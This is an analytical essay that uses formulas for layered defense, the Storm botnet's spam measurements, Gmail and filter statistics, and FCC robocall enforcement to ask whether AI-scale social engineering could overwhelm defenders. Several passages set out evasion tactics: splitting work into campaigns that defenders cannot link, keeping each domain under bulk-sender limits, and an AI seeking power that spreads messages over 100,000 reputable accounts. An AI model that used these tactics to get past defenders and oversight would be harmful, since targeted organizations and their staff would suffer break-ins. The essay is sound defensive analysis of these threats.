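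The number of layers needed to offset more attackers depends on how often each layer fails. Lohn also considers layers that fail 43% of the time, and finds that ten of them keep the chance that any of five attackers breaks in to one in a thousand. By his formula, keeping the same chance against five million attackers would take 27 layers. That many would be a heavy burden for a hospital because, as Lohn notes, every defense may slow people down or annoy them. If each layer failed only 10% of the time, ten would be enough against five million attackers.

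### Attackers who learn

These formulas assume that an attacker who fails starts again from the beginning. A smarter attacker would keep his progress. If the clerk's password works but the second login factor stops him, he can work on the second factor next. Against six layers that each fail one time in ten, an attacker who starts over needs about a million attempts on average. One who keeps his progress fails about nine times at each layer before getting through, so he needs about 60 attempts in all.

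Layers then protect mainly by giving the defender more chances to notice him. Lohn's formula for this case uses d for the chance that the defender detects any given attempt, u = 1 − d for the chance that it goes unnoticed, and A for the number of attackers:

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^A

The exponent n(1 − p)/p is the average number of failures before an attacker breaks every layer. A defender who notices the attacker at any point removes him and repairs all the layers.

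In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. Under the formula, the chance of even one break-in is less than 5%.

The formula is too reassuring because it uses the average number of failures for every attacker. Some attackers are lucky and fail less often, and among 100,000 attackers, those are the ones who get in. An attacker has about a 51% chance of breaking through each layer before giving himself away, so he gets past 15 in a row about once in 22,000 tries. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would manage it, and the chance of at least one break-in is about 99%. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 22 layers.

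Lohn's general conclusion still holds after this correction. Each added layer still stops about half of the remaining attackers, so the defender can offset a doubling of attackers by adding roughly one layer. But a defender who chose the number of layers from the published example would almost certainly suffer a break-in.

Lohn's model also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. This is reasonable for rival criminals but much less so for copies of one AI, which could pass on a working password privately, so the model may understate their chance of breaking in. It may also overstate the chance of a break-in because it ignores how repairs made after one attack hinder the rest. For example, changing a stolen password locks out everyone who has it. Lohn was less optimistic in an op-ed a few months earlier. According to CSET's online summary,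 *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he warned that layered defense could break down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale.

### When one deception opens several layers

Multiplying the chances of getting past each layer makes sense only if the attacker has to beat each one separately. Social engineers often don't have to, because the people who run the defenses can also switch them off. An advisory from the FBI (2023) and partner agencies, updated in July 2025, describes how the criminal group Scattered Spider posed as employees on calls to help desks. The callers convinced staff to reset an employee's password and move the second login factor to a device the criminals controlled, so one deception got them past two layers.

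Suppose that a deceived administrator opens four of the six layers in the earlier example. Each further attempt then has to get through only two layers, a 1 in 100 chance, and 1,000 attempts almost surely succeed. Even if the administrator falls for the story only one time in ten, the deception counts as one layer, so the six layers protect only as well as three. The chance of a break-in over 10,000 attempts rises from 1% to near certainty.

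*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), an earlier version of the model, represents milder cases with a factor f, which multiplies the chance of failure once for every layer after the first. An attempt therefore passes all n layers with chance f^(n−1) × p^n. If f is 2, each later layer is twice as likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed, and six layers give 10,000 attempts a 27% chance of a break-in instead of 1%.

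An attacker may also find a path that avoids most of the layers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls the chance of a breach an "OR-of-ANDs" because the attacker needs only one open path, but every layer on that path has to fail. A hospital that adds a seventh layer to its login page gains little if a call to the help desk bypasses five of the seven. For social engineering, the n in Lohn's formula should be the number of layers on the shortest path that a deceived person can open, which may be far smaller than the number of security products the organization has bought.

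Attackers can also be too similar. The 2019 model represents this with a factor g, and Lohn found that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among defenses hurts them. The direction of this effect is plausible, but much of its size comes from the formula raising g to the power N − 1. With 10,000 attackers and six layers, a g of only 1.001 produces a negative probability, which is impossible.

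A simpler method is to count the different things the attacker has tried. If 10,000 messages use 100 pretexts, and each pretext either always works against a given organization or never does, the attacker has effectively made 100 attempts. At s = 0.001, his chance of a break-in is 9.5%, whereas the first formula gives near certainty for 10,000 attempts. According to Lohn, worms and networks of hijacked computers have this weakness today, since their attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed. AI could remove it by making the attempts differ.

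### When one alarm stops the rest

Attempts with varied wording can still fail together if a defender can link them by something else, such as the domain they use. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each attempt succeeds with chance s = 0.001 and raises an alarm with chance d = 0.05, perhaps because the recipient reports it. The first alarm stops all further attempts, as a perfect aggregate countermeasure would.

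Each attempt can end in one of three ways. It succeeds quietly, with chance s(1 − d). It raises an alarm, with chance d. Or nothing happens and the attacker tries again. Only a quiet success or an alarm ends the campaign, so the chance that a campaign of unlimited length ends in success is the share of the first in the two together:

s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + d] = 0.00095 / 0.05095 ≈ 1.9%

An attacker with a million messages ready has the same 1.9% chance of a break-in as one with a thousand, because the campaign lasts only about 20 attempts on average. The chance reaches 1.2% after 20 attempts and nearly 1.9% after 100.

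Phishing exercises allow a rough check of the model. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) analyzed an exercise at an American financial technology company in which 10.4% of employees clicked and 9.6% reported the email. At those rates, the model puts the chance of a click before any report at just under one half. In the exercise, a click came first for 8 of the 17 email templates that drew both clicks and reports. Seventeen templates is a small sample, and getting a click is much easier than achieving a compromise, but the model is at least not wildly wrong about which comes first.

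In this model, an attacker gains more from avoiding alarms than from sending more messages. If he lowers the chance of an alarm from 5% to 0.5%, his chance of success rises from 1.9% to about 17%. He can also divide the work into campaigns that defenders cannot link, each with its own domains, servers and invented senders. The alarm that ends one campaign then leaves the others running. With 100 such campaigns the chance that at least one succeeds is

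1 − (1 − 0.0186)^100 ≈ 85%

These campaigns use about 2,000 messages in total, and 2,000 independent attempts would work about as well. Each new identity in effect gives the attacker another 20 attempts. He is therefore limited by how many separate identities he can obtain, and hardly at all by how many messages he has.

### How fast the alarm works

No real defender responds instantly. If another 100 messages take effect between the first alarm and the response, the attacker's chance in a single campaign rises from 1.9% to 11%, and if 1,000 do, it rises to 64%. If every message takes effect before anyone reacts, alarms make no difference and the first formula applies again, so a break-in is nearly certain at 10,000 attempts.

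This seems to favor sending all the messages at once. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) estimates that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received a phishing email, somebody would very probably report it within five minutes, but a program can deliver millions of messages in less time than that.

But a delivered message does no harm until the recipient reads it and acts on it, and some recipients will be asleep or in meetings. Rozema and Davis describe email systems that inspect links again when someone clicks them, so a block can protect everyone who has received the message but not yet opened the link. Lohn points out that AI cannot make phishing faster than its human victims respond, while defenders can deliberately slow an attack down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions. He also notes that attackers often act slowly on purpose, because fast activity sets off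 alerts. However, a slow campaign gives defenders more time to act on the first report.

### Trying the same people again

The first formula treats 1,000 attempts on one person like one attempt on each of 1,000 people. But some people are harder to fool than others, and a second message to someone who is never fooled does not raise the chance of a break-in.

The company in *Phishing in Organizations* sent eight different simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once. That is much closer to the 37% expected if everyone had the same 5.67% chance of clicking each time than to the 5.67% expected if the same people clicked every time and nobody else ever did.

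Warnings explain part of the remaining gap. The company put them on the emails to two-thirds of the employees, who clicked far less, and allowing for this reduces the expected figure to about 35%. People who clicked repeatedly account for some of the rest. Chance would have led about 8% of employees to click at least twice, but 9.8% did, and one person fell for six of the eight emails.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) found a similar pattern among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each received one simulated email a month for eight months, and the share who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once. If each person's responses had been independent, about 64% would have clicked at least once at those rates. A quarter of employees clicked at least twice, and 3.5% at least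 four times.

Repeated attempts on one person are therefore not independent, but over eight monthly messages an attacker gains nearly as much as the formula predicts. The experiments did not test whether detection would stop an attacker, because employees' reports did not stop the next month's email and UC San Diego Health had set its filters to let the messages through. Neither experiment tested 100 messages per person, at which point the formula predicts that nearly everyone would have clicked.

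### Running out of targets

An attacker can make 1,000 attempts on an organization with 1,000 employees before he has to approach anyone twice. At s = 0.001, that gives him a 63% chance of breaking in if nobody raises an alarm. To make a million attempts, he would have to approach each employee 1,000 times, and it is hard to believe that none of them would raise an alarm.

An attacker often has far fewer useful targets than the organization has employees. If only 20 administrators can open the system he wants, one attempt on each, at a 0.1% success rate, gives him a 2% chance of getting in. Raising that chance to 64% would require a 5% success rate per attempt, which is 50 times higher. With so few targets, he can't make up for weak persuasion by making more attempts, so he needs the kind of skill that Bostrom had in mind.

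A criminal who will take anyone's money does not have this problem, since he can target most people on the internet. He is limited by the cost of wasted attempts, as in Herley's formula. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of dogs' names. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning a million of them used to cost far more than the information was worth.

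An AI seeking power might need to break into particular organizations, perhaps several. If it needs ten specific companies and has an independent 63% chance at each, its chance of breaking into all ten is about 1%. If any ten out of 100 such companies would do, it would almost certainly succeed. Whether "one success may be enough" is true therefore affects the odds more than most improvements in persuasion would.

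### The quantities in combination

The number of messages affects the chance of a break-in only through four other quantities: how many campaigns the defender cannot link, how many messages take effect before the defender responds, how many layers each attempt has to pass, and how many people are worth deceiving. The table combines them in the illustrative model, where each layer fails one time in ten and each attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

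| Attack | Three layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|
| One linked campaign, instant response | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| One linked campaign, 1,000 more messages take effect before the response | 64% | 1.0% |
| 100 campaigns that cannot be linked, instant response | 85% | 1.9% |
| 100 such campaigns, 1,000 more messages each before the response | over 99.99% | 64% |
| Only 20 possible targets, one message each, no response at all | 2.0% | 0.02% |

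Two additional layers help the defender about as much as linking all 100 campaigns would. They are also the better choice for a defender who cannot tell whether the campaigns are linked, provided that no single deceived person can open several layers at once. But if attempts come in 100 separate campaigns and the defender responds slowly, the attacker has more than a 50% chance of breaking in even against five layers. With 20 possible targets, his chance stays at 2% or less no matter how slowly the defender responds, unless he approaches the same people again or becomes more convincing.

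## What happened to email spam as its volume grew?

Email spam is a long-running case in which detecting one attempt can stop many linked ones. As spammers sent more, mail providers used the volume itself to recognize them, and the return on each message fell to almost nothing. Spammers compensated by sending even more, and some of them stayed in business.

### How providers use volume against a sender

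Suppose a spammer emails the warning about a full mailbox to a million addresses. Some of these are spam traps, addresses that defenders create and never use for real correspondence, so any mail they receive is almost certainly unsolicited. If one address in 10,000 on the spammer's list is a trap, a mailing to 100 addresses has about a 1% chance of hitting one, while a mailing to a million will hit about 100. The trap's operator then adds the sending computer's IP address to a blocklist, and mail servers that check the list can refuse everything from that computer without reading it.

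Large providers also keep their own records of how senders behave. Kumaran writes in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that Google's filters weigh the sender's IP address and domain, whether a bulk sender has authenticated its mail, and what users have done with earlier messages. New mail from a domain that recently drew complaints therefore starts with a bad reputation.

Reputation is worth little if anyone can forge the sender's name, as email originally allowed. Three standards make forgery harder, and Sakis (2026), in *AS9031519*, explains how they fit together:

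- SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain.
- DKIM is a digital seal that the sending server puts on each message.
- DMARC is the domain owner's public instruction on what to do with mail that claims to come from the domain but matches neither the list nor the seal.

None of the three proves that a sender is honest. A criminal can register a domain, set up all three and pass every check. But he then has to send from his own domain, and a provider that blocks that domain blocks the rest of the mail he sends from it.

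The provider also compares messages with one another. It can reduce an email's text, links or attachment to a short code called a fingerprint, which changes little or not at all when the spammer alters a few words. Once one message proves fraudulent, the provider can look for others with a similar fingerprint. Google similarly compares new links with known bad ones, and can warn users when they click. It also holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages for a slower check.

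Recipients supply the last signal when they report an email as spam, and the provider can then remove copies it has already delivered. Microsoft (2026) calls its removal of emails after delivery an "increasingly critical backstop".

All of these methods except authentication work better when the sender sends many similar emails. A single email to a payroll clerk about her conference probably wouldn't hit a trap or match a fingerprint.

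### Storm's 350 million pharmacy messages

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) provides the best measurement of how little each spam message achieves. The researchers studied Storm, a botnet, which is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's "worker" computers sent the spam, and its "proxy" computers passed on orders from the criminals' servers. The researchers let Storm infect some of their own machines, which became proxies. They then changed the links in the orders passing through these machines, so that spam Storm was sending anyway led to harmless copies of the criminals' websites.

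The researchers followed three campaigns in March and April. One advertised an online pharmacy. The other two, "Postcard" and "April Fool", invited people to install a program to view an electronic postcard. In the criminals' version, the program added the victim's computer to the botnet.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
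| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or runs of the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages targeted per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

The pharmacy campaign, on which Herley based his generic spammer, would have earned about $2,700. Paying someone else to send the spam would have cost roughly ten times that, at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. The researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5% of the network, and the researchers estimated that the whole network made about $7,000 a day from pharmacy spam. The trade also needed banks willing to process card payments, which gave defenders another way to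 attack it.

### Did filters or indifference stop the rest?

Spam filters explain only part of the drop from 347.6 million messages to 28 attempted purchases. Mail servers accepted about one message in four, and they rejected some of the others only because the address did not exist. One accepted message in about 7,900 led to a visit, and one visitor in 376 tried to buy something. Spam filters don't operate between a website and its checkout, so that last loss reflects the visitors' lack of interest.

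Kanich and colleagues could not separate filtering from recipients' indifference at the middle step, because they could not see how many accepted messages reached an inbox. They could, however, track messages sent to test accounts they had added to Storm's mailing lists. About 1 in 14,600 of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail and 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. A commercial filter in the researchers' own department, set slightly more leniently than usual, let through 1 in 760.

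These rates can't have been typical. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 pharmacy messages would have reached an inbox, and 44% of the recipients would have had to visit the site to account for the recorded visits. At the commercial filter's rate, 455,000 messages would have arrived and 2.3% of recipients would have visited, which still seems high for a pill advertisement. Most of the visitors probably used providers with weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many domains that seemed to have no effective protection, each receiving only a little of the spam.

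The postcard campaigns are closer to social engineering because they relied on a false story rather than a product. About 8% of visitors to each postcard site ran the program, while 0.3% of pharmacy visitors tried to buy. Postcard spam needed 47 times fewer messages per success than pharmacy spam, and the April Fool version needed 70 times fewer. People who saw the false story were fairly easy to fool, and the attacker's main difficulty was reaching them.

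Even so, each postcard message had only about a 4 in a million chance of compromising a computer. That rate was enough for Storm because any computer would do and the messages cost almost nothing to send. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers to the botnet per day. The scaling argument was correct about this attacker, even though filters at the largest providers stopped more than 99.9% of its mail.

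### What blocklists did to the botnet

Storm spread its spam across thousands of computers, but most of them still ended up on a blocklist. Kanich and colleagues checked a list of 4 to 6 million IP addresses that had sent mail to spam traps. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% were on the list. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive instructions, and the rest were added after a median of an hour and a half. Most domains accepted less mail from a computer once it was listed, although their filters may also have begun to recognize the messages by then.

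Defenders' programs also inspected the links sooner than most people did. Almost 30% of their visits to the pharmacy site came within 20 seconds of Storm sending the message. Only about 10% of human visitors clicked immediately, and another 10% took between a week and a month. A block that starts an hour after the mailing can therefore still protect many recipients.

Storm's templates also inserted different subject lines and other details so that each message was distinct, though a language model could vary messages far more. According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters had forced spammers to vary their messages, just as blocklists had forced them to send through other people's computers. The volume of spam grew partly because spammers had to send more messages to get the same number past the filters, and by 2008 the worldwide total had passed an estimated 120 billion a day.

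Shutting down botnets' control servers had a larger but temporary effect. In November 2008, internet carriers cut off McColo, a California hosting company that housed the control servers of several large botnets. These botnets sent spam from many addresses but kept their control servers in one place, so worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once. Within months, spammers had rebuilt their networks and the volume was back near its old level.

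### Gmail's figures today

In October 2023, Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reported that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Google still uses the same percentage. The volume has apparently not changed much either, since Google's undated page *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives a figure of nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14.4 billion a day.

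If the 15 billion messages blocked each day are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million still get through. This is an upper limit, because Google says it blocks "more than" 99.9%. Gmail has 3 billion users (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*), so the average user would receive one such message every 200 days. That is a minor nuisance for the user, but it could still be worthwhile for attackers. If one in a thousand of those 15 million messages led to a compromised account, attackers would gain 15,000 accounts a day.

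The overall rate is also a poor measure of how well Gmail stops phishing, because phishing is a small part of unwanted mail. *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, October 2026) reported that Gmail blocks more than 100 million phishing attempts a day, less than 1% of everything it blocks. If all 15 million missed messages were phishing, Gmail would be missing about 13% of phishing while still stopping 99.9% of unwanted mail. The true share is probably much lower, but the 99.9% figure does not rule out 13%. Crude bulk mail is so common that a filter can score very well overall even if it does badly on rarer, better-crafted messages.

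Laurie Richardson, who heads Google's trust and safety work, told Ramírez that the job is "a game of volume". Her teams look for patterns of behavior and the people behind them, and try to use signals from one Google product in the others. Google then has two chances to notice an attacker who uses the same identity for email and fraudulent advertisements.

Google also reports improvement over time. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) says that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google had trained a new language model on spam, and it blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports per day. A drop that large in a month of unusually heavy traffic suggests that the filters improved, although users may also have reported fewer scams because the scams were more convincing. Wen expected a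 second wave once attackers had adjusted.

### Rules for bulk senders

Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints low. Red Sift (2025), a company that sells authentication software, gives the complaint limit as 0.3%, or three reports per 1,000 messages.

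Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats Google's results for 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them. Gmail blocks that many messages in about 18 days. The 265 billion figure also doesn't measure a fall in spam, because both shops and spammers can reduce unauthenticated mail by adding a DKIM signature to their messages, without sending any fewer. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also notes that most marketers chose a DMARC setting that requests no action from receiving servers against forgeries.

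Enforcement has become stricter since then. In May 2025, Outlook.com began sending unauthenticated mail to the junk folder if it came from a domain that sends more than 5,000 emails a day, with outright rejection to follow, according to Microsoft's *Announcements*. Gmail increased its temporary and permanent rejections from November 2025, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

An attacker with money could get around the threshold of 5,000 by sending a million messages a day from about 200 domains, keeping each just below it. Buying new domains every day at $10 each would add a fifth of a cent to the three-cent cost of a tailored email. Complaints would probably hurt him more, because Google's filters learn from them whatever the sender's size. In the exercise that Rozema and Davis analyzed, 9.6% of employees reported the phishing email, 32 times the 0.3% limit for bulk senders.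 Gmail users are surely less likely to report phishing than employees with security training, but they would have to be far less likely for such a campaign to stay under that limit.

Stricter rules also block legitimate mail. *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's free email service refused some legitimate business mail from November 6 to 9, 2026. Microsoft blamed a faulty update to its spam rules and reversed it. The senders received error messages, but the recipients never learned that anything was missing. *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* (Alaa) reports a slower change in which the share of bulk senders' mail that reached Gmail inboxes fell from 91% to 82% between the first and third quarters of 2026. Recipients may not miss many of those newsletters, but a provider cannot filter invoices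 and job offers as aggressively, and a good pretext imitates those messages.

### What independent tests measure

Google's and Microsoft's figures describe their own products, but the testing organization Virus Bulletin compares commercial filters every quarter. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a May 2026 test that sent 97,781 spam emails through ten full commercial products and one free one as the emails arrived.

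| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the commercial products | 99.4% to 99.99% | 99.5% to 99.99% | 0 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd Premium | 93.0% | 94.1% | 2 of 1,177 |
| Rspamd (free) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 39 of 1,177 |

The results support Google's claim in that good filters stop more than 99% of bulk spam. But protection depends heavily on the filter. An organization using the free product as tested would have let through nearly half of the phishing emails.

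Most of the test emails (77,157) came from Project Honey Pot, a network of spam traps. An email normally reaches a trap because its sender is mailing long lists of addresses, so the test mainly covers attackers who have already exposed themselves by mass mailing. The commercial filter in Braunschweig flagged only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails, most of which were written for one person. The products were different, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but the wide gap suggests that a filter's success against mass mail is a poor guide to its success against tailored mail.

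Most of the emails that the filters struggled with in May relied on somebody else's good reputation. One attacker put a phishing message inside a support ticket on Jira, a widely used service from the software company Atlassian, so Atlassian's own servers sent it with a valid DKIM signature. Another sent a fake purchase order from what was probably a stolen Microsoft 365 account. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's own system rated it unlikely to be spam. A provider can block a spammer's domain without affecting anybody else, but if it blocked Atlassian, thousands of companies would lose their support tickets.

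In the September round, nine of the ten commercial products again earned an award, and Răileanu and Luca again singled out phishing from authenticated senders. One fake invoice came through Amazon's bulk email service and linked to a page that checked each visitor's browser and redirected it accordingly. An automated scanner could easily be shown only a harmless decoy. This weakens the defense that had worked against Storm, in which programs inspected the links before most people clicked.

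### Spam's survival and low-volume fraud

Spam never went away. Senders would not keep producing 15 billion messages a day for Gmail to block if nobody earned anything from them. Together, countermeasures made each message nearly worthless without making the whole business unprofitable, because spammers can take whichever victims the filters miss. But an attacker who needs to deceive one of 20 administrators at a well-protected company gains nothing from a weak filter somewhere else.

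Business email compromise is a harder case for the skeptics. In this fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, often from a hijacked account, and asks an employee to make a payment or change bank details. A few messages may be enough, and they need not contain a link or an attachment, so filters that rely on repetition have little to compare. The fraud's success fits the claim that volume exposes attackers, since these criminals avoid exposure by sending few messages. It also shows that low-volume deception can get past defenses that have nearly defeated mass mail.

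An AI could write a million emails of this kind and send only a few from each account, so that no sender's volume looked high. At ten emails per account, it would need 100,000 accounts with good reputations.

Stolen accounts can supply some of these, because each success gives the attacker another mailbox to send from, much as each postcard victim gave Storm another computer. To sustain the supply, each account has to yield at least one new account before its owner or provider stops it. An account that lasts for 20 messages therefore needs a compromise rate of at least 5% per message. The postcard spam's rate was far below that, at one success in 265,000 messages, and Storm could grow only because its computers sent so many. In Braunschweig 10% of recipients clicked, but fewer would have been compromised. An email from a colleague's real account might succeed more often.

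## What has stopped robocalls, and what has not?

Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice. Telephone companies have less information to act on than email providers, because they must decide whether to connect a call before anyone has spoken. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone service, has nearly eliminated one enormous robocall operation, but Americans still receive about four billion robocalls a month.

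### How a call reaches a phone

Robocallers mostly work over the internet, using software that can dial thousands of numbers at once and show any caller ID. Suppose a criminal abroad calls a hospital's payroll clerk and makes the hospital's own number appear on her screen, which is called spoofing. His phone company passes the call to a gateway provider, a US company that takes in calls from abroad. The gateway provider may send it through several other carriers before it reaches the clerk's phone company. Any company on the route can refuse the call, but each deals only with the companies just before and after it, and most know nothing about the caller.

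US carriers try to expose spoofing with STIR/SHAKEN, a system of digital signatures. The company that signs the call also gives it one of three levels of attestation:

- **A:** The company knows the customer and confirms the customer's right to use the number.
- **B:** The company knows the customer but cannot vouch for the number.
- **C:** The company can vouch only for where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

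The clerk's phone company checks the signature and can then connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

Many calls arrive without a signature. According to TNS (2026), a company that sells call analytics to carriers, 85% of the traffic between the seven largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of the traffic between smaller carriers, which rose to only about 20% by mid-2026. Many smaller carriers still use older switching equipment that strips out signatures and is expensive to replace. TNS (2026) warns that robocallers hide their campaigns among these carriers, much as spammers relied on mail providers with weak filters.

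Even an A-level attestation does not prove that a call is honest. TNS (2026) found in its half-year report that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A, compared with about 79% of all traffic between the largest carriers in 2025 (85% of calls were signed, and 93% of those had an A). A call with an A is therefore less likely to be spoofed, but a phone company that trusted every A would still let through about one spoofed call in six. Carriers also tag 10% to 12% of the calls that pass the signature check as unwanted, since a telemarketer can make nuisance calls from a number he has the right to use.

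### Decoy numbers and tracebacks

Defenders can also compare calls with one another. YouMail, which makes a free call-blocking app, recognizes robocalls by their calling patterns, by users' reports and by audio fingerprints, which identify a recording that many people have received. When the app recognizes a robocaller, the phone doesn't ring, and the caller hears a message that the number is out of service. Some companies also run honeypots, which are phone numbers that belong to no customer and work like the spam traps that caught Storm.

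Investigators can trace a bad call once somebody has noticed it. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, first asks the company whose customer received the call which company passed it on. It then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the caller.

The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a letter to the New York carrier RGTN USA, describes calls that three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics received on their personal cell phones within 42 minutes on May 1, 2026. The caller posed as the company's IT department, displayed the company's own toll-free number and asked them to find and forward internal emails. Blue-Grace complained to the FCC three days later. The traceback led to RGTN, which had received the calls from a Swiss company, TheSwissXperts. TheSwissXperts had received them from GUGUcompany, which did not answer the investigators,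 so the traceback ended there.

The investigation was still useful, because other suspicious calls had taken the same route from TheSwissXperts through RGTN. They included calls spoofed to look as if they came from a police department, false reports of emergencies, and recorded messages in the names of Coinbase, Amazon and Walmart. The shared route linked these calls to a request from an IT department, a connection that software comparing only the wording would have had no basis to make.

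Honeypots detected the recorded messages, but the calls to Blue-Grace came to light because the company complained. Three calls to selected employees will almost never reach a honeypot, so tracing a small, targeted campaign depends on someone noticing and reporting it.

It is also slow. Blocklists typically caught a new Storm computer within an hour and a half, but the FCC sent its letter to RGTN 115 days after the calls to Blue-Grace. The letter is a notice of suspected violations rather than a final ruling, and it started several clocks:

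1. RGTN had 48 hours to curb the illegal traffic. If it failed, other carriers were free to block all of its calls.
2. It had 14 days to investigate, block the suspicious traffic and report back.
3. If its response is inadequate, the FCC can issue an initial order and give RGTN a chance to reply.
4. A final order can follow up to a year later. Carriers that take calls from RGTN must then refuse all of them, starting 30 days after the order.

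The FCC can also start proceedings to remove a carrier from its Robocall Mitigation Database. Once a carrier is removed, other carriers are not allowed to accept calls directly from it. Some of the delay is justified, because cutting off a carrier also cuts off its honest customers.

### The auto-warranty operation

The FCC's clearest success was against a network of companies that sold vehicle service contracts by falsely presenting them as car warranties. The FCC (2023) called it the largest illegal robocall operation it had ever investigated. In three months of 2021, the network made more than five billion calls to more than 500 million phone numbers, or about ten per number.

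The network used more than a million caller IDs, each on about 5,000 calls on average, so blocking one number removed about a millionth of its supply. It also did business under eight company names. Lifetime bans on telemarketing had evidently not stopped two of its central figures, Roy Cox and Aaron Michael Jones.

The FCC opened an investigation, sent cease-and-desist letters to specific providers and authorized phone companies to cut off the calls. In 2022 it ordered every US voice provider to stop carrying traffic associated with certain members of the network. The FCC reported that the auto-warranty calls then fell by 99%. In August 2023 it fined the network $299,997,000, or about six cents per call. The network did not respond when the FCC proposed the fine.

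The order worked because it targeted the people and companies behind the calls, who were much harder to replace than caller IDs. It is an almost pure example of an aggregate countermeasure. Once the FCC had linked billions of calls to one operation, a single decision stopped nearly all of them.

But the operation had been running since at least 2018, so the decision came about four years late. In the illustrative model of linked attempts, a delay of 1,000 messages gave the attacker better than even odds, and this network made five billion calls in three months. Losing phone service in the fourth year hurts a business that needs new customers every week, but it would not have hurt an attacker who wanted one administrator's password and could have had it in the first week.

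The 99% drop also covers only calls about car warranties, and the FCC's announcement doesn't give the dates it compared. If some of the callers had switched to pitching loans, the figure would not have included their new calls.

### Why the total has not collapsed

YouMail estimates that Americans received roughly 50 to 55 billion robocalls in each of the five years to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. At that rate, five billion calls in three months would be more than a third of that quarter's robocalls. The FCC and YouMail count differently, so the true share may have been smaller. Even so, the loss of such a large caller should have visibly lowered the yearly totals, and it didn't. Either the operation had already shrunk before the order, or other callers made up for much of the lost volume.

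The estimates for 2026 are somewhat lower. The table combines figures from Enterprise Security Tech's *Robocalls Dip in February 2026 but Billions of Spam Calls Still Reach* (2026), YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) and ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). The parts do not quite add up because of rounding.

| Robocalls in 2026 (billions) | February | June | July |
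|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketing and scams | 2.16 | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| Notifications | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| Payment reminders | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Total | 3.8 | 4.25 | 4.35 |

July's total was the highest in a year, but the total for the previous 12 months, 48.7 billion, was the lowest since September 2022. About half of the calls in July were notifications and payment reminders, many of which people presumably want. Those calls account for the whole increase since February, if YouMail sorted calls the same way in both months. Unwanted calls stayed at a little over two billion.

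Within that group, however, scams are growing. TransNexus' *Robocall trends in July 2026* (2026), which uses YouMail's data, reports that scam calls rose 14% from June to July, to nearly 1.2 billion, and made up 27% of all robocalls. The July total was 8% higher than in July 2025.

These figures estimate how many robocalls are placed, not how many people hear. YouMail extrapolates from calls to its own users, including those its app blocks before the phone rings. The total could therefore stay steady even if blocking improved, as it could for email spam.

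Complaint data are more encouraging. Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026) summarizes a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. People made 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 fiscal year, more than the year before, but complaints about illegal robocalls were still far below their 2017 peak. The agency attributes the drop to its lawsuits against internet phone companies and the makers of dialing software. Some of the drop may instead be because people no longer answer unknown numbers or no longer bother to complain.

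### Fifty thousand numbers for one loan offer

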